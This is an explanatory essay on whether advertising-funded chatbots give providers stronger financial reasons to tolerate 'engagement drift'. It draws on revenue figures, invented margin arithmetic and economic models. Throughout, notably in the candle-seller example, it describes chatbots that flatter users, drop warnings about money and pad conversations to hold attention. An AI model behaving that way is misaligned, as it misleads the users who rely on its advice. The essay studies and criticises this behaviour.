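# Whether advertising-funded chatbots strengthen incentives to tolerate engagement drift

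## Engagement drift and how chatbots are paid for

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude keeps changing after its release. Its provider, the company that runs it, retrains the underlying language model, rewrites the standing instructions that steer it and adds features, often several times a year. Engagement drift is when such changes gradually move the chatbot toward whatever makes people stay or return, especially agreeable answers. ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026, which extends an old worry about newspapers and television to chatbots. A provider that sells its users' attention to advertisers may be slow to fix a product that has become too good at holding that attention.

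In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a chatbot that she will leave her job next month to sell candles online and that her savings cover two months' rent, and she asks what it thinks. In spring, it says that two months' rent is a small reserve, asks how many candles she has sold, and suggests running the shop in the evenings first. By autumn, after a few updates, it responds to the same message by saying that leaving takes courage, praising her enthusiasm, and offering to help with her resignation letter or a name for the shop. Nothing in the autumn answer is false, but it leaves out the warning about money, and the offers at the end invite her to write again.

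The fault in that answer is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interest warrant. Drift can take other forms, such as ending every answer with a teasing question, but sycophancy worries people most because it makes the advice itself worse.

### How drift arises after release

Nobody at the provider has to want the autumn answer. Ordinary methods of improving a chatbot can produce it.

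Engagement drift starts with ratings. ChatGPT and most of its rivals put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers, and providers can use the clicks to train the next version to give more of the kind of answer that people approved. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60 in 100 people in the candle seller's position would approve the encouraging answer and 45 the cautious one. They would click within seconds, long before anyone knew whether the shop had failed. The encouraging answer would therefore get more approval in the training data, and training on that data would make the model slightly more encouraging.

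The provider then runs an A/B test, giving randomly chosen users different versions of the product and comparing what they do. Much of what the provider can count is engagement, or measured use, such as messages sent, minutes spent and days active. Two common measures are daily active users, the number of people who use the product on a given day, and retention, the share of users who are still using it, or still paying for it, after a given period. If the more encouraging version brings back one percent more people over two weeks, it looks like the better product, and the provider releases it to everyone. The test ends too early to record slower harms, such as the candle seller running out of money for rent.

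Each update starts from the previous version. Each change may be so small that a reviewer who compares consecutive versions sees hardly any difference, even though the answers from spring and autumn are clearly different.

Memory can also cause engagement drift, without any retraining. Many chatbots keep notes on a user and on past conversations, and the software gives these notes to the model when it writes a new answer. If the notes record that the candle seller likes encouragement and dislikes lectures, the answers she gets will become more encouraging while other users' answers stay the same. A tester using a new account would not see this change.

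Optimizing for user ratings and retention also produces real improvements, which makes engagement drift hard to diagnose. People press thumbs-up for correct answers and come back to a tool that works. A provider therefore cannot tell from a rise in retention alone whether its chatbot has become more useful or more flattering. It needs a separate test, such as giving the model a set of bad plans and counting how often it objects.

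### Noticing drift, and deciding what to do about it

People discussing chatbots and advertising tend to conflate whether drift occurs, whether the provider notices it, and whether the provider has a financial reason to correct it.

Whether engagement drift occurs depends mostly on how a chatbot is trained and tested, and providers with quite different sources of income use the same methods. A thumbs-up button collects the same kind of feedback from subscribers as from users who see advertisements. A chatbot becoming flattering is therefore poor evidence, on its own, about advertising. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for flattery in April 2025, about nine months before it announced any advertisements.

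Correcting drift means rolling back an update, retraining the model or giving users' ratings less weight. This takes staff time, and if people liked the drifted version, it also reduces engagement somewhat. How much revenue the provider loses as a result depends on who pays it and for what, so advertising could change the size of the loss.

A provider tolerates drift when it leaves such a change in place although it knows of the change or could readily have found it. The definition covers changes the provider could readily have found because a company could otherwise clear itself by never running the test. The source of income could therefore also affect tolerance by giving a company a financial reason not to look. A provider that looked with reasonable care and missed the change has not tolerated it. Tolerating drift does not require bad intent. A team does so if it sees its model object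 to fewer bad plans, judges the decline minor and releases the update because retention is up.

### Who pays, and for what

Providers draw on four main sources of income.

| Revenue model | Who pays | What the payment is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat-rate subscription | Usually the person who chats | A month's access at a fixed price, whether the subscriber uses it a little or a lot |
| Enterprise contract | An employer or other organisation | Access for its staff |
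| Usage pricing | Mostly software developers and firms that build the model into their own products | Each unit of text that the model processes |
| Advertising | Advertisers | Clicks on an advertisement, or views by the thousand |

The difference between the enterprise and subscription rows shows up in retention figures. Recon Analytics, a consultancy that surveys American AI users every month, put six-month retention among paying customers in early 2026 at 71 percent for ChatGPT, 74 percent for both Claude and Gemini, and 92 percent for Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot's lead overstates how satisfied its users are, because most of the paying ones hold licences that came with their employer's Microsoft 365 contract, and individual employees cannot cancel those licences. An enterprise chatbot could therefore please or annoy its users for quite a while before its provider's income changed.

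Usage pricing matters most at Anthropic. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* compares it to an electricity meter, in that a firm that builds Claude into its own app pays for whatever the app's users consume. Usage fees made up $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, about 80 percent, and subscriptions made up the rest. The two categories overlap, since subscribers get a set amount of use for a fixed fee and can pay for more when they reach the limit. A company with no advertisers can therefore still earn more when people use its product more.

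Chatbot providers normally mix sources of income, so "advertising-funded" usually describes part of a provider's income and seldom the whole company. OpenAI has all four kinds of income, and some of its users bring in two kinds at once. Someone on ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, pays $8 a month in the United States and also sees advertisements. A user on the free plan brings in advertising money now and might subscribe later, and these two sources of income can conflict. Recon Analytics asked nearly 25,000 free users of ChatGPT what they would be willing to pay. Those who opened it several times a day named $11.80 a month on average, against $4.92 for those who opened it a few times a month. The consultancy concludes that advertisements add friction for the people who were closest to subscribing. That forecast relies on what people say they would pay, which is often more than they actually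 pay, but the conflict is real enough.

### ChatGPT's first ten months with advertisements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" as recently as 2024. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced advertising in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which also brought the Go plan to the United States. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, traces that plan to a trial in India in August 2025.

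OpenAI's American test of advertisements in ChatGPT began on 9 February. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), it covered logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans, while the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans had no advertisements. Free users could switch off the advertisements in exchange for fewer messages a day. The advertisements were labelled and appeared below the answer, and OpenAI promised that they would not influence what ChatGPT says.

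OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. In March it was taking in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and OpenAI was preparing pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May it opened a self-service tool that let small firms buy advertisements without going through its sales staff. By 11 August it had expanded to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced a run rate of $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers and availability in more than 40 countries. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and OpenAI had not yet collected $1 billion from advertisers.

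By 21 October, ChatGPT carried ads in 89 countries, including 26 that OpenAI added that day, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* confirms that the Free and Go plans still had ads and that Plus, Pro and Enterprise still had none.

### Where the other providers stand

Google's use of advertisements differs by product. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app, its direct counterpart to ChatGPT. Recon Analytics predicts that this will change before the end of 2027. Google has tested advertisements since May 2025 in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, which also runs on Gemini models. In late October 2026 it announced that it would extend them to markets outside the United States. Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%* quotes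 Philipp Schindler, the company's chief business officer, telling investors that AI Mode had been earning less than ordinary search and that this had held growth back.

The expansion covers ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, according to the Romanian report *Google anunță și mai multe reclame în motorul de căutare*. In the United States, Google is adding "multi-turn ads", which place sponsored results at several points in a conversation as the user refines a request. Longer conversations have room for more of these advertisements, so this format ties income more closely to conversation length than a single advertisement at the start would.

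Microsoft sells advertising around its assistant, Copilot, and Amazon does the same with its shopping chatbot, Rufus. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an early 2026 essay from Schneier on Security, lists both. Advertisements came to Copilot a few months after Perplexity, an AI search company, first tried them in 2024. By February 2026, Perplexity's executives were telling reporters that they were phasing advertisements out because they feared losing users' trust.

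Meta's arrangement is less direct. It announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can therefore earn advertising money from a chat that contains no advertisements. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay for a place in the suggestions made by Grok, xAI's chatbot. He was describing plans, so his statement is weak evidence of what Grok's users see at the end of 2026.

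Anthropic carries no advertisements. It filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its stock-market listing, on 26 October, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising plan or sponsored answer in the business the filing describes. The company says that once advertising counts toward revenue targets, pressure to maximise engagement can begin to shape the product, which is close to the hypothesis examined here. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it bought Super Bowl commercials to mock ChatGPT's advertisements. Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas*, written in November after the shares had begun trading, cites several advertising consultants who expect Anthropic to start carrying advertisements. Digiday itself adds that Anthropic pays to serve free users who may never subscribe, and that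 Netflix also refused advertisements for years until it lost subscribers.

### How large the advertising income is

OpenAI's total revenue run rate in August was more than $40 billion, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. One billion dollars is at most about 2.5 percent of that total.

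All of these numbers are unaudited, and the later ones do not agree with each other. OpenAI told investors in September that its run rate was about $50 billion, according to the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), while The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) put it at nearly $70 billion at the end of the same month. Measured against either total, August's advertising would make up 2 percent of revenue or less, but advertising may also have grown since August, so this could understate its share. Revenue for the whole third quarter is perhaps a steadier yardstick, and it was $10 billion, again according to press reports of an investor presentation. If advertisements had earned at the August pace throughout the quarter, they would have brought in $250 million, which is again 2.5 percent.

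PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. Recon Analytics found a paying share of around 23 percent, which suggests that its American respondents are a poor guide to ChatGPT's users worldwide. More than nine in ten weekly users therefore pay nothing, and advertising is the only way OpenAI earns money directly from their chats. According to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, Benji Shomair, who runs monetisation at OpenAI, told an industry conference in November that the company's mission "actually requires" an advertising business because far more people will use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it.

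So far these users bring in less than a dollar each per year, based on a billion dollars a year spread over more than a billion weekly users. Many of them, however, live where advertisements started late or have not started. One Go subscriber at the American price pays $96 a year. On these figures, a free user who subscribes is worth far more to OpenAI than one who keeps seeing advertisements.

A provider deciding how its chatbot should behave will also consider what advertising might earn later. OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue by the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, and Recon Analytics forecasts a run rate of $4 billion to $8 billion in 2027. Advertisers' early results make this growth uncertain. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* reported in late November that, of 30 large brands that shared their returns from July to September, 52 percent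 had struggled to earn back what they spent and 26 percent had matched or beaten their results on Google. This sample is too small to be conclusive. Even at the top of Recon's forecast, OpenAI would depend far less on advertising than Google, which gets 80 to 90 percent of its revenue from it, according to the Schneier essay.

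## What correcting drift costs under subscriptions, business contracts and advertising

A provider's incentive to tolerate a particular case of drift depends on what one more message, or one more month, from the same user is worth to it. Advertising's share of the company's income is a poor guide to this. A provider gains by leaving drift alone when the profit this adds over the whole time users stay exceeds the expected cost in lost trust, legal trouble and damaged reputation. Expected cost is the damage multiplied by its probability, so a scandal that would cost $50 per user and has a one in ten chance of happening has an expected cost of $5 per user.

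The rule covers only financial incentives. A provider may lose money by correcting drift because its staff think flattering people is wrong, or may tolerate drift that loses money because nobody has calculated what it costs.

Doing the sum requires a way of adding up profit over time. A user's monthly margin is what the provider earns from her in a month minus what it spends on running the chatbot for her. If the same share of users leaves every month, the average stay in months is one divided by that share, so a provider that loses a tenth of its users each month keeps the average user for ten months. This gives:

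lifetime margin = monthly margin ÷ monthly leaving rate

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) values a subscriber with a fraction of the same form, but it discounts future money and assumes that subscribers never leave. The fraction here has no discount, so it slightly overstates any gain from longer stays.

### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented except the $20 subscription price. In an interview that Willison quotes, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that he chose that price in a hurry after sending users a short questionnaire, and that many other companies then copied it.

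Before the drift, a typical user sends 200 messages a month, and 90 percent of users stay from one month to the next. Drift raises these figures to 220 messages and 91 percent. A subscriber pays $20 a month, and each of her messages costs the provider 2 cents. An ad-funded user pays nothing, but each of her messages brings in an average of 3 cents from advertisers and costs the provider 1 cent because she gets a smaller model. A business seat has the same price and running cost as the subscription, but the employer decides whether to renew it, regardless of how pleasant the chat is.

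| | Monthly margin before drift | Monthly margin after drift | Lifetime margin before | Lifetime margin after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriber | $16.00 | $15.60 | $160 | $173 | up 8% |
| Ad-funded user | $4.00 | $4.40 | $40 | $49 | up 22% |
| Business seat | $16.00 | $15.60 | $160 | $156 | down 2.5% |

The rise in retention lengthens the average stay from 10 months to about 11.1, which alone would raise lifetime margin by 11 percent for both the subscriber and the ad-funded user. But the 20 extra messages cost the subscription provider 40 cents a month and earn the ad-funded provider the same amount. An ad-funded provider therefore gains from both retention and volume, while a provider charging a flat fee gains from retention but loses money on volume.

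In dollars, though, the subscription provider gains more from the drift, at $13.33 per user against $8.89 for the ad-funded provider. The ad-funded gain matches it only if advertisers pay 4 cents a message instead of 3. Whether the percentage or the dollar gain matters more depends on the company. For a company funded entirely by advertising, the drift would raise profit from users by 22 percent, which is a lot to give up. A company with both subscribers and ad-funded users has to multiply each dollar gain by the number of users, and a free product normally has far more of them. OpenAI has roughly eleven nonpaying users for every paying one.

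The two providers' incentives differ most when a change makes people chat more without making them stay. Suppose the chatbot starts ending every answer with a teasing question. Messages rise to 220, but the nagging drives a few people away and retention falls from 90 to 89.5 percent. The ad-funded provider still gains about 5 percent, while the subscription provider loses 7 percent. With 220 messages, the subscription provider needs retention of at least 90.25 percent to come out ahead, and the ad-funded provider needs only 89 percent. Both would be tempted by flattery that people enjoy and come back for, but only the ad-funded provider would be tempted to pad conversations.

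The hypothetical retention rate is probably too low for paying customers. Recon Analytics found that 71 percent of ChatGPT's paying users were still paying after six months, which would imply a monthly retention rate of about 94.5 percent if the same share left each month. An extra percentage point of retention is worth more at that rate because fewer users are leaving, so the point prevents a larger share of departures. If both users start at that rate, the same drift raises the subscriber's lifetime margin by 19 percent and the ad-funded user's by 34 percent. Advertising still creates the stronger incentive to tolerate drift, but the subscription provider now has a strong incentive too.

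### Whether the extra messages earn anything

The example assumes that each of the 20 extra messages earns as much from advertisers as each of the first 200. If the extra messages carry no advertisements, the ad-funded provider still pays to answer them, so its monthly margin falls to $3.80 and its lifetime gain shrinks from 22 percent to about 6 percent, below the subscription provider's 8 percent. The two percentage gains are equal when the extra messages bring in half a cent each.

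Many of the extra messages that drift produces would probably earn little from advertising, because they often have nothing to do with buying. If the candle seller spends the evening asking whether her resignation letter sounds brave enough, few advertisers have a reason to pay for a place beside the answer, though more would if she asked about glass jars. OpenAI also closes some sensitive conversations to advertising. Google faced the same limit in search. Mobile Dev Memo's *Affiliate links, personalized ads, and chatbot revenue optimization* quotes a 2020 company post in which Google said that, on average, 80 percent of searches over the previous four years had no ads at the top of the results.

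The way advertisers pay may also limit how much ad revenue a chatbot company loses by correcting drift. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reports that advertisers in most ChatGPT campaigns now pay for clicks or for results such as sales. A woman who needs one set of jars may click once a month whether she sends 200 messages or 220.

Mobile Dev Memo, which favours advertising as the business model for chatbots, gives a reason to expect the opposite. Advertisers on social media mostly target people by their past behaviour and pay little attention to what they are reading at the time. If advertisers did the same on chatbots, an advertisement for jars could appear beside the resignation letter, and the number of advertisements would vary little between conversations. Extra talk would then earn about as much as any other talk, and the 22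 percent gain would return. The size of the incentive therefore depends a good deal on whether advertisers target the topic or the person.

ChatGPT's actual advertising income is well below the example's 3 cents a message. The analyst firm New Street Research, whose model Digiday describes, expects 45.9 billion commercial chats in 2026, with advertisements on a fifth of all chats. August's run rate of $1 billion works out to about 2 cents per commercial chat. If the commercial chats are the fifth that carry advertisements, the average over all chats is less than half a cent. The average per message is lower still, because a chat can contain many messages.

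New Street had assumed about $5 a click and now thinks this may be too high. A working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, also cited in Digiday's report, suggests why. American online shops took $0.89 in sales per paid visit from ChatGPT, against $2.45 from Google Search. A shop cannot keep paying $5 for visits like that, though a bank or a software firm might. Earning 3 cents a message takes one click in about 167 messages at $5 a click, or one in about 17 at 50 cents.

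Low advertising earnings can reverse the result. If a message brings in half a cent and costs 1 cent to answer, the provider loses $1 a month on an ad-funded user before the drift and $1.10 after it. She also stays longer, so the provider's lifetime loss on her grows from $10 to about $12, and correcting the drift would save money. With figures like these, the provider would have a reason to tolerate the drift only if it hoped to earn more from advertising later or to sell her a subscription.

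### Running costs

In the example, extra messages hurt a subscription provider only because it pays for the computing. At 2 cents a message, drift stops being profitable once a subscriber sends 500 messages a month. At that level, drift lowers the provider's monthly margin on her from $10 to $9 but lengthens her stay from 10 months to 11.1, so the provider earns $100 in total with or without it. Above 500 messages, the provider would gain by correcting the drift. Above 1,000, she costs more to serve than she pays, and keeping her longer adds to the loss.

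Some subscribers may well be unprofitable. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why I Deleted ChatGPT After Three Years*, a newsletter essay from January 2026, claims that OpenAI made no profit even on customers who paid $200 a month. It puts the cost of a GPT-5 query at "pennies" without a breakdown, so it is weak evidence about the average subscriber.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2025 Anthropic kept 12 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and that a year later it kept 85 cents. If the provider in the $20 subscription example keeps 12 cents of each dollar before drift, the drift cuts lifetime margin from $24 to about $7. If it keeps 85 cents, the same drift raises lifetime margin from $170 to about $186. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, so its margin on flat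 subscriptions may differ. Still, cheaper computing weakens a flat-fee provider's one incentive to prefer shorter conversations. If running costs were zero, drift would raise the subscriber's lifetime margin by the full 11 percent that comes from retention.

Falling costs also make it easier to give messages away. On 6 August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced unlimited text chats for the Free and Go plans, the two that carry advertisements. Limits on images and file uploads remained. Free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna, which Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* identifies as the smallest model in its family. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a version of the larger Sol model that writes more focused answers and corrects users when simply agreeing would not help.

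This fits the arithmetic, since OpenAI removed the limit on chats where advertisers pay and shortened answers where users pay a flat fee. It is weak evidence about motive, because many people prefer short answers and OpenAI presents unlimited chats as a way to widen access. The announcement is better evidence about costs, because a company would be unlikely to offer unlimited text to hundreds of millions of people unless each message was cheap or it expected habitual use to bring in revenue later.

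### Usage pricing

If a provider charges 10 cents a message instead of $20 a month, a user who sends 200 messages still pays $20. After drift raises her usage to 220 messages, she pays $22, and her lifetime margin to the provider rises from $160 to about $196. The 22 percent gain is the same as under advertising, but at $36 per user it is four times as large in dollars.

Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from usage fees and expects them to remain "the substantial majority" of it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains another figure from the filing, a net revenue retention of about 900 percent. Customers who together spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spend about $900, even after subtracting those who cut back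 or left. Firms are giving Claude far more work, much of it in software that runs without anyone chatting, and drift cannot explain growth of that size.

Usage pricing limits the temptation to pad conversations because the customer receives a bill. If an employer caps spending at $20 per worker, enough for 200 messages, the provider gains nothing by stretching a 200-message job to 220, and the employer gets less work for its money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America in June as entering its "AI sticker shock phase". The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40 percent reported cost savings from AI below 10 percent.

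Buyers in that mood look for waste. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

Advertising provides no equivalent check on overlong conversations. The user isn't billed for the extra messages, and the advertiser pays for clicks or views, so neither loses money on a wasted message. The user loses time, but she may not notice if she is enjoying the chat.

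### When the buyer is not the user

Under business contracts, drift loses the provider money because the user it pleases does not decide whether to renew. An analyst may be delighted when a chatbot praises her weak sales forecast, but her employer pays for both the chatbot and the mistake. Advertising also separates the payer from the user, but an advertiser wants the user's attention and perhaps her business, whereas an employer wants her to do good work.

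However, a small rise in renewals would remove this protection. If happier staff raised monthly renewal from 90 percent to just above 90.25 percent, the drift would become profitable on business seats as well. That could happen even if no manager cared about flattery, because many employers check how often staff use a tool before renewing it, and staff use a pleasant tool more. A manager who chats with the product herself may also renew it because she likes it. On the other hand, the example does not account for employers that test the answers for errors, who could punish drift more heavily than any individual subscriber would.

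Changes in business pricing are also reversing the result. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced its fixed-fee business seats, at $40 or $200 a month, with a cheaper seat plus a separate charge for usage. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* explains that the old seats made sense only while most users consumed a small fraction of what they had paid for, and that automated agents ended this. Forrester sees OpenAI and Google moving the same way.

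Suppose the hypothetical seat instead costs $10 a month plus 5 cents a message, still $20 for 200 messages. After the drift, the provider's monthly margin rises from $16 to $16.60 instead of falling to $15.60, because the provider now charges for the extra messages. The employer's choice about renewal has not changed.

### Free users who might subscribe

Users of an ad-funded chatbot can also become subscribers, which brings the provider's interests closer to those of a subscription business. Suppose 1% of free users subscribe each month, so about 10% subscribe over an average stay. If a subscriber is worth $160, the chance of a subscription adds $16 to the $40 the provider earns from showing each free user advertisements. After the drift, users stay longer and have more time to subscribe, and the total per user rises from $56 to about $68.

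That assumes people who use the flattering version subscribe as often as those who used the honest one. They might subscribe less often if people pay because they trust the answers, since a chatbot that praises every plan is harder to trust. In the example, drift would have to cut the monthly rate of subscribing by almost two thirds before the provider lost money. But if advertisements only cover the cost of the free messages, which is closer to ChatGPT's present position, a fall of about one sixth would be enough.

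The evidence on who subscribes gives a little support to both sides. Recon Analytics found that 18 percent of free ChatGPT users who open it several times a day say they would never pay, compared with 38 percent of those who open it a few times a month. People who already find ChatGPT valuable probably use it more and are more willing to pay, so pushing a casual user into longer chats would not necessarily make her more likely to subscribe. A provider could still conclude from these figures that more use leads to more subscriptions.

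On a free plan without advertisements, each message only costs the provider money until the user subscribes. With the same invented figures, a free user costs the provider about $4 over her stay before the drift and about $5 after it, including the chance that she subscribes. Correcting the drift therefore saves a little money, whereas with advertisements it would lose the provider $12 per user. If 2 percent of free users subscribed each month instead of 1, the provider would gain financially from drift even without advertisements. This matters for Anthropic, whose free access to Claude cost up to $640 million in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. Recon Analytics estimates that roughly 43 percent of Claude's free users become paying ones, nearly double ChatGPT's share.

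### How large a penalty would cancel the gain

The remaining part of the decision rule is the expected cost of leaving drift alone. A provider may have to pay a monetary penalty, such as a fine or settlement, or may lose users who find out about the drift. These two penalties deter different providers.

| | Gain from drift, and the expected fine per user that cancels it | Expected share of users leaving at once that cancels it |
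| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriber | $13.33 | 7.7% |
| Ad-funded user | $8.89 | 18.2% |
| Ad-funded user, no advertisements on the extra messages | $2.22 | 5.3% |
| User on usage pricing | $35.56 | 18.2% |
| Business seat at a fixed price | No gain to cancel | No gain to cancel |

An expected fine of $10 per user would make drift unprofitable for the ad-funded provider but leave the subscription provider with a small gain. An expected loss of 10 percent of users would make drift unprofitable for the subscription provider but not for the ad-funded one, because losing a subscriber costs more than three times as much future profit as losing an ad-funded user. Because these are expected losses, an unlikely scandal would have to drive away a much larger share of users to have the same effect. If the chance of exposure is one in four, exposure would have to drive away about 31 percent of subscribers,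 or 73 percent of ad-funded users, to cancel the gain from drift.

Public evidence on how many users would leave is poor, and most of it concerns advertisements rather than drift. Digiday's *As ChatGPT's growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* (2026) collected posts from January by Reddit users who had switched to a rival or promised to do so at the first advertisement. The Algorithmic Bridge, whose author deleted ChatGPT, predicted that most people would complain but stay. Drift is harder to notice than an advertisement because a flattered user has little reason to suspect that the answers have changed. Users would probably leave in large numbers only if a journalist, researcher or court case revealed the drift.

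If a company with several sources of income leaves drift uncorrected in one product, the resulting scandal can also drive away customers who never used that product. OpenAI already runs different models for its ad-carrying and ad-free plans, so it could in principle correct drift in the ad-free plans and leave it in the others. If this raised advertising profit by 22 percent, total profit would rise by less than 0.6 percent, given that advertising is 2.5 percent of revenue and assuming equal profit margins. Losing about 0.6 percent of subscription, business and developer income over the scandal would cancel the gain. If advertising grew to a quarter of revenue, it would take a loss of about 7 percent of that other income to cancel the gain.

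## What economic models predict about advertising and product quality

The calculations in the previous section assumed the effects of drift, such as 20 extra messages a month, and showed who would profit from them. Economists who study online platforms usually start with what users want and how a platform earns its money, then work out which product the platform would offer. Most of this work concerns social media, video and news. Only two of the seven papers below are about chatbots and none is about flattery, so their results have to be adapted, which in places reverses them.

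### Longer sessions and less satisfied users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform whose goal is to make its user happy but which can measure only how long she stays. Their model leaves out money. They compare the platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because his guests keep emptying it, even though some of them hope he will take it away.

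The user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as her real ones. She goes through a series of items, which for a chatbot would be replies. Four quantities describe her situation:

- v̄ is the average value of a reply to her reflective side.
- W is what she would get from spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each reply, that her reflective side still has a use for another one.
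- p is the probability that a reply sets off an impulse to carry on, which the paper calls moreishness.

When the impulse strikes, she continues without thinking about it. Her reflective side can close the app only when the impulse is absent. A session therefore has a useful part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) replies on average, followed by p/(1 − p) replies that she would rather have skipped. Each useful reply is worth v̄ − W to her, and each wasted one costs her W. Writing T for the length of a session and S for her net benefit from it, the expected values are:

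E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, she stays away and both values are zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.8, which gives a useful part of five replies worth 1 each. The platform then makes its replies more moreish and changes nothing else.

| p | Expected session length, E[T] | Expected net benefit, E[S] |
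| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, where engagement doubles and then collapses as the user goes "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value that gives the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. If the platform had instead left p at zero and improved its replies, raising q to 0.9 and v̄ to 2.1, sessions would also have grown from 5 replies to 10, but the user's benefit would have risen from 5 to 11. Both changes would give the same result in an A/B test that measures session length.

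Moreishness can also come with added value. If v̄ rises with p, for example as 2 + 0.8p, the user does best at p = 0.5, where a session of six replies gives her a benefit of 6. Sessions are longest at about p = 0.9, where she reads nearly 14 replies and gains nothing. Warmth in a chatbot probably works like this. Some encouragement helps the candle seller finish costing her jars, but a lot of it prolongs the session with talk about how brave she is.

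The model includes no advertisers, so a provider funded entirely by subscriptions could follow the same path if it interpreted long sessions as a sign of satisfaction. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of other data can help a platform work out which kind of content it is serving. For a chatbot, a set of bad plans would be such data.

The model assumes that the user judges correctly, before she opens the app, what a visit will be worth to her. She therefore quits abruptly once p passes 5/6, which limits the damage. This assumption suits flattery badly, because flattery can distort her judgement. If the candle seller believed that v̄ was 3 when it was really 2, she would keep coming back past that point, until p reached 10/11. Her sessions would then last 15 replies and leave her worse off by 5 each time.

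### Rivals competing for the same user

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models several platforms that offer a free service to one consumer and earn more the more attention she gives them. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service, denoted d. A higher d makes the service less worth joining, but makes every further minute more tempting once she has joined. She sees each platform's d, decides which ones to join, and then divides her attention among them, up to some maximum.

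An example function from the paper shows why companies are tempted to raise d. The consumer's benefit from a platform depends on her minutes there minus d, with diminishing returns, so d acts like wasted minutes. Suppose she splits 60 minutes equally between two chatbots, neither of them addictive. If one raises d from zero to 10, she gets the most from her hour by giving it 35 minutes and its rival 25, which leaves 25 useful minutes on each. If the rival then does the same, she returns to 30 minutes on each, of which only 20 are useful. She has lost a third of her useful time, and neither company has gained any attention.

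A monopolist facing the same 60-minute limit would get the user's whole hour anyway, so it would gain nothing from making its product more addictive (raising d). Competition therefore makes the product worse when attention is scarce. When the user has time to spare, competition makes the product better. A monopolist can then raise d to extend her use because she has no alternative, while rivals must keep d low or she will drop one of them. The paper also finds that if raising d costs money, the platforms may make their products more addictive than is good even for their own profits.

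It is hard to say which case describes chatbots. Most people probably don't use ChatGPT so much that they have to spend less time with Claude. But a long evening conversation competes with television and social media for people's time, and if these count as rivals, attention looks much scarcer.

Ichihashi and Kim then solve a version in which platforms earn only from prices that do not depend on attention. Every platform sets its addictiveness, d, to zero, because addictiveness would discourage people from joining without bringing in revenue. A flat-rate subscription comes close to such a price, but usage pricing does not, since the bill grows with use. They add that under some conditions the consumer can be better off with the free and addictive platforms. If she refuses one of them, she gains unusually large benefits from spending more time on the others, so each platform has to offer her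 more value to keep her.

The result for flat prices is stronger than in the previous section's invented comparison, where a flat-fee provider still gained 8 percent from drift. The consumer in *Addictive Platforms* recognises addictiveness before she joins and dislikes it, so it can only drive customers away from a flat-fee provider. But people in the invented comparison enjoyed the flattery and renewed more often. The model therefore applies better to teasing questions at the end of every answer than to praise.

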